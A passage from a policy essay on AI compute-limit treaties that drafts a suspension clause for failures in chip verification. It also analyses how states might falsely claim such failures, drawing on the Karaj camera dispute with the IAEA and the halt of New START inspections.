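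In a no-fault failure, this rule would make B give up chips worth about $31 billion only because it could no longer trust A's records. B might stay to avoid that, but it might also leave without giving up the chips, or never join. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also suggest stronger barriers, such as switches that let each side disable the other's chips. But a flaw in the chips might let their owner bypass such a switch, so the switch would be least reliable when a verification layer is found broken.

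The two drafts differ most on who decides. Under Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China could at first amend the treaty between themselves, so they could add a suspension clause during a crisis if both wanted one. The model treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a council of 15 states that can extend emergency technical changes by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Amendments are slower, and every party must accept them. Even the faster of the two amendment routes gives each party 90 days to reject a change, so a suspension clause would have to be in that treaty from the start.

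### What a suspension clause should contain

The Vienna Convention gives drafters wide latitude to write a special suspension clause. Article 57 permits suspension under a treaty's terms, Article 44 lets a treaty allow partial suspension, and Article 72 lets it keep chosen duties in force during a suspension.

The duty to supply attested records should stop as soon as the expert panel confirms the failure, because neither party can perform it properly. The training ceiling needs far more protection. A party should be able to suspend it only after the repairs and temporary limits have had time to work, and only if the remaining checks would probably miss a forbidden run. High costs alone should not justify suspending it, because data-centre owners would then have less reason to install new taps.

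Any suspension should apply equally to both parties, even if only one asks for it. It should also be partial. A sensible limit is the largest run that the remaining checks could miss, so that each party may do openly about as much as the other might be doing in secret. Suppose the panel finds that a party could divert 5% of its chips for 100 days without detection. Those 50,000 chips could perform

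50,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 1.7 × 10^26 operations

and this would become the temporary ceiling. The panel should also limit the number of such runs, because a million chips could complete 18 of them in 90 days.

Some duties must stay in force during a suspension, or the treaty could not resume. Parties should never tamper with monitoring equipment, destroy records or keep inspectors out, and they should continue to declare their chips and report flaws. If the clause calls these duties essential to the treaty's object and purpose, violating one is more likely to count as a material breach under Article 60, which would let the other party respond lawfully.

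The suspension should end on a fixed date without a new vote, because a party that gained from the suspension could otherwise block the treaty from resuming. The following wording would cover these points.

> 1. When the expert panel confirms that a verification layer has failed through neither party's fault, the duty to supply records from that layer stops for both parties. The failure is not a breach of this Agreement.
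>
> 2. If, at least 180 days later, the panel finds that the remaining checks would probably miss a training run above the ceiling, either party may suspend the ceiling on 30 days' written notice. The suspension applies equally to both parties.
>
> 3. During a suspension, each party may carry out one training run above the ceiling, up to a size that the panel sets. That size shall not exceed the largest run that the remaining checks could miss. The party shall announce the run 14 days before it begins and admit resident inspectors. All other temporary limits stay in force.
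>
> 4. The duties to leave monitoring equipment intact, preserve records, declare chips, report flaws and admit inspectors apply at all times. These duties are essential to the object and purpose of this Agreement.
>
> 5. A suspension ends after 90 days, or earlier if the panel finds that the checks are adequate again. The panel may renew it once, and each party may then carry out one more run under paragraph 3. When the suspension ends, the ceiling applies again automatically, and any unfinished run above it must stop within two days.
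>
> 6. A party loses no legal right by continuing to comply during a failure. Neither party may rely on the failure itself as a change of circumstances or a state of necessity.

Paragraph 6 removes the pressure to protest early that Article 45 creates. It also bars parties from pleading necessity, which a treaty may do under the rule the International Court of Justice applied to Hungary. Models trained during a suspension also need a rule. A party could keep such a model but not train it further, because the model's training total would already exceed the normal ceiling.

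### Applying the clause to A and B

| What the experts find | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|
| The flaw is in the firmware, and the repair takes about five months | The duty to supply records stops, then resumes site by site; the ceiling stays |
| The flaw is in the silicon, but the taps are sound | The ceiling stays, and large training continues at the tapped sites |
| The taps share the flaw, but the slow lines still prevent large runs | The ceiling stays, and large training waits for new taps |
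| The taps share the flaw, and large runs are possible across the slow lines | Either party may suspend the ceiling |
| A refuses to admit inspectors | B may treat this as a breach and suspend under Article 60 |

In the fourth case, the panel could make its finding on day 180, and B could suspend the ceiling from day 210. A run of 1.7 × 10^26 operations would take 50 days on 100,000 chips, so each party could announce one and finish it within the 90 days. With one renewal, the suspension would end on day 390. The new chips would still be about two years away, but the parties would have had 13 months to install taps that did not share the flaw. If they had not, they would have to negotiate something new, or one of them would probably leave.

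### Whether the clause weakens the treaty

One objection is that states will take compliance less seriously if they know they can suspend the ceiling. Companies might prepare large runs in advance and press their governments to use the clause. The Danube judgment supports part of this objection, since the court read the grounds for ending a treaty narrowly to keep treaties stable.

However, the proposed clause is harder to use than a withdrawal clause. A party can withdraw on its own decision with perhaps 90 days' notice. To suspend the ceiling, it needs two findings by a panel it does not control and has to wait at least 210 days. The clause is therefore more useful to a state that wants to keep the treaty but cannot justify full compliance at home than to one determined to escape the limits.

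Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often governments would use the clause. Suppose a failure this serious would lead to withdrawal 40% of the time without the clause and 30% of the time with it. If a suspension does a quarter as much damage as a withdrawal, the clause is worth having if parties use it in fewer than 40% of such failures. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real ones, but the example shows why the conditions for using the clause should be strict and why a suspension should do as little damage as possible.

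Scher and colleagues would have a stronger objection that if a model above the ceiling could endanger everyone, allowing both sides to train one makes matters worse, even if it is fair. A matching allowance makes sense if the parties fear falling behind each other more than they fear the models. If they mainly fear the models, the clause should omit paragraphs 2, 3 and 5, and governments would have to accept that some states may withdraw.

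## Preventing false claims of failure from becoming a way out

The rules for a failed verification layer give relief to a party that has done nothing wrong, so a party that wants relief has a reason to claim a failure. For states A and B, that relief could eventually include a suspension of the training ceiling. A could also use a claim against B, because the standstill would hold back B's data centres and the surge in inspections would send A's people into them. A state that was behind in AI might welcome both, even though it would face the same restrictions.

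### Four ways to abuse the rules

A could invent a flaw by announcing that its engineers no longer trust the chips and refusing, on security grounds, to say why. It could exaggerate a real flaw by using a weakness in old firmware on 50,000 chips to reject the records of all one million chips. It could cause a failure, for example by cutting the cable to a network tap. Or it could report a real flaw honestly and then block the repair by refusing visas to inspectors or disputing every fix.

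The most convincing pretext would be a real flaw. Attacks like TEE.fail are cheap, so A's intelligence agency could probably find a similar one, keep it in reserve, and announce it when A wanted to escape the ceiling. The demonstration would succeed, and B would have to respond whatever A's motive, because others could exploit the flaw too. Motive should therefore affect penalties and how much relief A receives, but not whether the parties keep trusting the chips.

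### Signs of a pretext

B cannot observe A's motive, but it can observe what A does after making the claim.

| | An honest worry | A pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | A hands over samples promptly | A refuses, or sets conditions that nobody can meet |
| Other checks | A accepts inspectors in place of the suspect instrument | A rejects the substitutes too |
| The agreed limits | A keeps to them and lets B confirm it | A promises to keep to them but blocks the means of confirming it |
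| Scope | A names the device type and the dates | A's claim covers everything |
| Reasons | They stay the same, and the complaint ends once someone meets it | They change whenever someone answers them |

Whether A accepts other checks is probably the best sign, because they could expose a dishonest party and would burden an honest one fairly little. A bare promise to keep to the limits is the weakest, since either kind of party can make it. No sign is conclusive, because an honest government might refuse joint tests to protect a military site. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's claim is a pretext, and that a party with a pretext is four times as likely as an honest one to refuse joint testing. A refusal then raises the chance to 50%, which is a good reason for more inspection but not for an accusation.

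### The cameras at Karaj

IAEA cameras were still recording at the Karaj workshop, which made centrifuge parts near Tehran, when saboteurs attacked it on 23 June 2021. Iran blamed Israel and removed the agency's four cameras. The IAEA reported that when inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

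On 12 September Iran agreed to let IAEA inspectors service the agency's equipment. According to the IAEA, they did so later that month at every necessary location except the workshop at Karaj. Inspectors tried to enter the workshop once in September and twice in October, and Iran turned them away each time (Davenport, 2021, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*).

Iranian officials gave several reasons. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in September that the cameras were unnecessary because the other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal had not kept their commitments (Daily Pioneer, *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*). Iran's envoy to the IAEA argued that the September agreement did not cover Karaj because the site was still under security and judicial investigation (EA WorldView, 2021). On 28 October Iran told the IAEA that it was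 investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, and asked the agency to lift the cameras' legal immunity.

The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the idea that the cameras had helped anyone. The IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2021) explains that the cameras are commercial models, which the agency checks on delivery and keeps under surveillance afterward. Grossi kept the immunity in place but offered to let Iranian officials examine the cameras with inspectors present. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera*, he showed reporters a similar camera in December and said it was not connected to any network and that physical tampering would leave a trace.

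Iran and the IAEA reached a deal on 15 December. Four days later the agency gave Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse, and by the end of the month it had installed new cameras at Karaj, according to the IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2022). The workshop had gone without cameras for six months, but the technical examination and the installation together took less than two weeks.

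Some of the evidence suggests that Iran's worry was sincere. The attack was real, and a government that has just been attacked has good reason to examine foreign equipment at the site. Iran also moved the production line to Isfahan in January 2022, which is consistent with a fear of further attacks.

Other facts fit that explanation badly. In September, Iran let the agency service its cameras at other sites, which is odd if Iran thought the cameras were helping saboteurs. In October, inspectors offered just to check whether production had resumed, and Iran refused that too. Davenport reports that officials told The Wall Street Journal the workshop had restarted in August and had made parts for about 170 centrifuges.

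The timing of the settlement is ambiguous too. ISNA's *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021) says that Iran agreed because its investigations were mostly complete, the IAEA had condemned the sabotage, and Iranian experts would be able to check the new cameras. But the United States had threatened to call a special meeting of the agency's board. *Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'* (Sinaiee, 2021) reports that Eslami said Iran wanted to avoid "giving excuses to enemies" during talks on lifting sanctions. Iran may have had a real security fear and also used it as leverage. This would explain most of these facts, but the public evidence cannot establish it.

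No one outside Iran knows what happened in the workshop either. The Journal reported that there was no evidence that Iran had diverted centrifuges, but *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) points out that the IAEA had no way of knowing whether it had. An Iranian official said that the sabotage had destroyed the missing storage device (Press TV, *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack*, 2021). Grossi had doubts about this, and *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) lists it among the questions that the deal left open.

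The settlement restored very little evidence. Iran kept the footage, and the new cameras stayed at Karaj for only about three weeks. The IAEA reported that inspectors sealed the machines there on 22 January and removed the cameras because production was moving to Isfahan. In June, inspectors removed the cameras at Isfahan on Iran's orders.

An AI agreement could copy Grossi's offer of a joint examination, but the parties should test the suspect devices, under both sides' seals, rather than a sample. Examining a sample camera shows how the design works but not what happened to the four cameras at Karaj.

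### How the New START inspections stopped

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and neither accused the other of anything. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and in August it announced an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection.

Russia said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, so resuming inspections would favour the United States. The State Department replied that the sanctions it had imposed over Ukraine did not prevent Russian inspections (Bugos, 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). The two countries also disagreed about a treaty clause that let a party temporarily exempt facilities. The United States argued that the clause was for specific conditions at particular facilities, and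 that Russia had not named any.

The treaty's commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo at the end of November, but Russia postponed the meeting. It did so the day before, according to Bugos (2022), in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*, or four days before, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in an American law journal. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, cited technical concerns and the war in Ukraine. He also said that "the decision was made at the political level", the Arms Control Association reported. The treaty required the meeting to be held within 45 days of the requested date, and Russia refused to reschedule it.

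On 31 January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and for not holding the meeting. It did not accuse Russia of having too many weapons. Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads the previous September, one below the limit, and American officials thought it was probably still under the limit at the end of 2022. One of them called both violations "easily remedied".

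Three weeks later, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. The Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach. It also accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", which it said was a fundamental change of circumstances. The ministry promised that Russia would stay within the numerical limits and continue to announce missile launches.

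The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its half-yearly data in March, published its overall totals anyway in May, and stopped sending Russia daily notifications in June. It described the measures as proportionate and reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

By November 2022 Russian officials were openly linking the dispute to the war, so solving the visa problem would probably not have been enough. But this does not prove that they invented the problem in August. The restrictions existed, and Russian crews may have had real trouble getting papers. The commission could have compared the visa applications with the replies, but it never met. Russia seems to have kept to the limits while inspections were stopped, which suggests that it wanted to pressure Washington more than to hide a build-up.

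The pandemic pause is the more useful warning for an AI agreement. Both sides stopped inspections in good faith, but after more than two years without them, one side could easily refuse to let them resume. Any suspension of checks should end automatically unless both parties renew it, and other checks should begin the day the suspension does.

### Safeguards, and how they could hurt an honest party

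The sealed-chip demonstration is the best protection against invented flaws, and testing each chip model and firmware version separately makes it hard to exaggerate a real one. But the demonstration doesn't protect against a real flaw that A has kept in reserve, and an honest party can fail it. A's experts might have good theoretical evidence of an attack but no working version, as the AI companies did in the cryptography case of 2026. If the parties ignored every claim without a demonstration, they would go on trusting a chip that a better-equipped state might already have broken.

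Making the claimant share the burden is less reliable. The standstill would already restrict A as well as B, but a state planning few large training runs would lose little by it. The parties could add a penalty, such as a deposit that A forfeits if its claim fails. But in the earlier calculation, at a 2% monthly chance of discovery, reporting under the safe harbour left A only 3.7 points better off than silence, so a larger expected penalty would make silence the better choice. If honest parties failed to prove 40% of their claims, they would lose an average of 4 points from a 10-point deposit, which is more than that margin. A should therefore lose the deposit only if the panel finds that it knew the claim was false.

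Any claim of failure could also automatically trigger substitute inspections, starting at the claimant's own sites. A party that made a false claim to avoid scrutiny would then face more of it. At Karaj, such a rule would have put inspectors in the workshop while the cameras were out. But an honest party that reported a real failure would risk exposing its data centres to a rival, perhaps just after an attack. To reduce that risk, neutral inspectors could make the first visits, and a lottery could choose the sites.

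The chips should keep sending records while the panel considers the claim. In the ten days allowed for a provisional finding, A's million chips could do enough computing for three runs at the ceiling. If A could withhold its records for that time, it could hide those runs even if the panel rejected its claim. If the records are stored and count again once the claim is rejected, A gains nothing by making a false claim.

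Repeated claims are a problem because each one imposes provisional measures on both parties. A state that made a new claim every month could keep those measures in force for 120 days a year. The treaty should set a quota that counts only rejected claims, because a limit on all claims would also block honest ones. Chip security features have had dozens of known flaws in a single year, so a party might discover several serious ones in that time. After two rejections in a year, a party would have to demonstrate a flaw before another claim could trigger provisional measures, but it would still have to report any flaws it found.

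Finally, a party that delays the repair should not benefit from the delay. A party that held up samples, visas or inspections could lose the large run that the suspension clause allows, while the other party keeps its own. But B could cause the delay and blame A, for example by holding back replacement chips if the chipmaker is in B's territory. The neutral custodian should therefore log every request and reply, including visa applications, and the panel should count against a party only the delays it could have avoided. Such a log would have resolved much of the factual question about Russian visas.

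### A strict and a lenient rule for A and B

Most of these safeguards depend on how much proof a claim needs. Suppose that over many years the parties make 100 true claims and 50 false ones. Under a strict rule, a claim has no effect until a laboratory demonstrates the flaw, which laboratories can do for 60% of real flaws and no invented ones. Under a lenient rule, two votes on the five-member panel are enough. If each member is right 80% of the time, as before, the panel accepts 99% of true claims and 26% of false ones.

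| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 60 | 99 |
| True claims rejected | 40 | 1 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 13 |
| False claims rejected | 50 | 37 |

Which rule is better depends on what happens after a claim is accepted. Suppose rejecting a true claim does 10 points of harm, because the parties go on relying on records that somebody may be forging. The strict rule then does 400 points of harm in total. The lenient rule does 10 points plus 13 times the harm of accepting a false claim.

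| What an accepted claim triggers | Cost of accepting a false claim | Total, strict rule | Total, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections and stored records | 1 | 400 | 23 |
| A standstill as well | 5 | 400 | 75 |
| A right to exceed the ceiling | 100 | 400 | 1,310 |

The lenient rule does less harm overall unless accepting a false claim causes more than about 30 points of harm, three times as much as rejecting a true one. Political appointees would lower that threshold. If one member always supports A and another always supports B, A needs one more vote from the remaining three, and the panel accepts about 49% of A's false claims. If such a panel heard all 50 false claims, it would accept 24 of them, and the threshold would fall to about 16 points. The lenient rule would still be the better choice for inspections and a short standstill.

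These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the number of false claims stays the same. States would probably make more false claims if doing so could win them the right to exceed the ceiling. Refusing relief from the ceiling when a claim is true would also do less harm, because the extra inspections would already have begun. Both points favour a strict rule for granting relief.

The parties should therefore use both rules. Two votes would be enough to start inspections, store the records and hold off very large training runs. Suspending the ceiling should take a successful demonstration as well as the panel findings the clause already requires. This would hurt an honest party that was right about a flaw but could not demonstrate it. The extra inspections and the standstill would still protect that party, and if those were not enough, it could give notice and withdraw.
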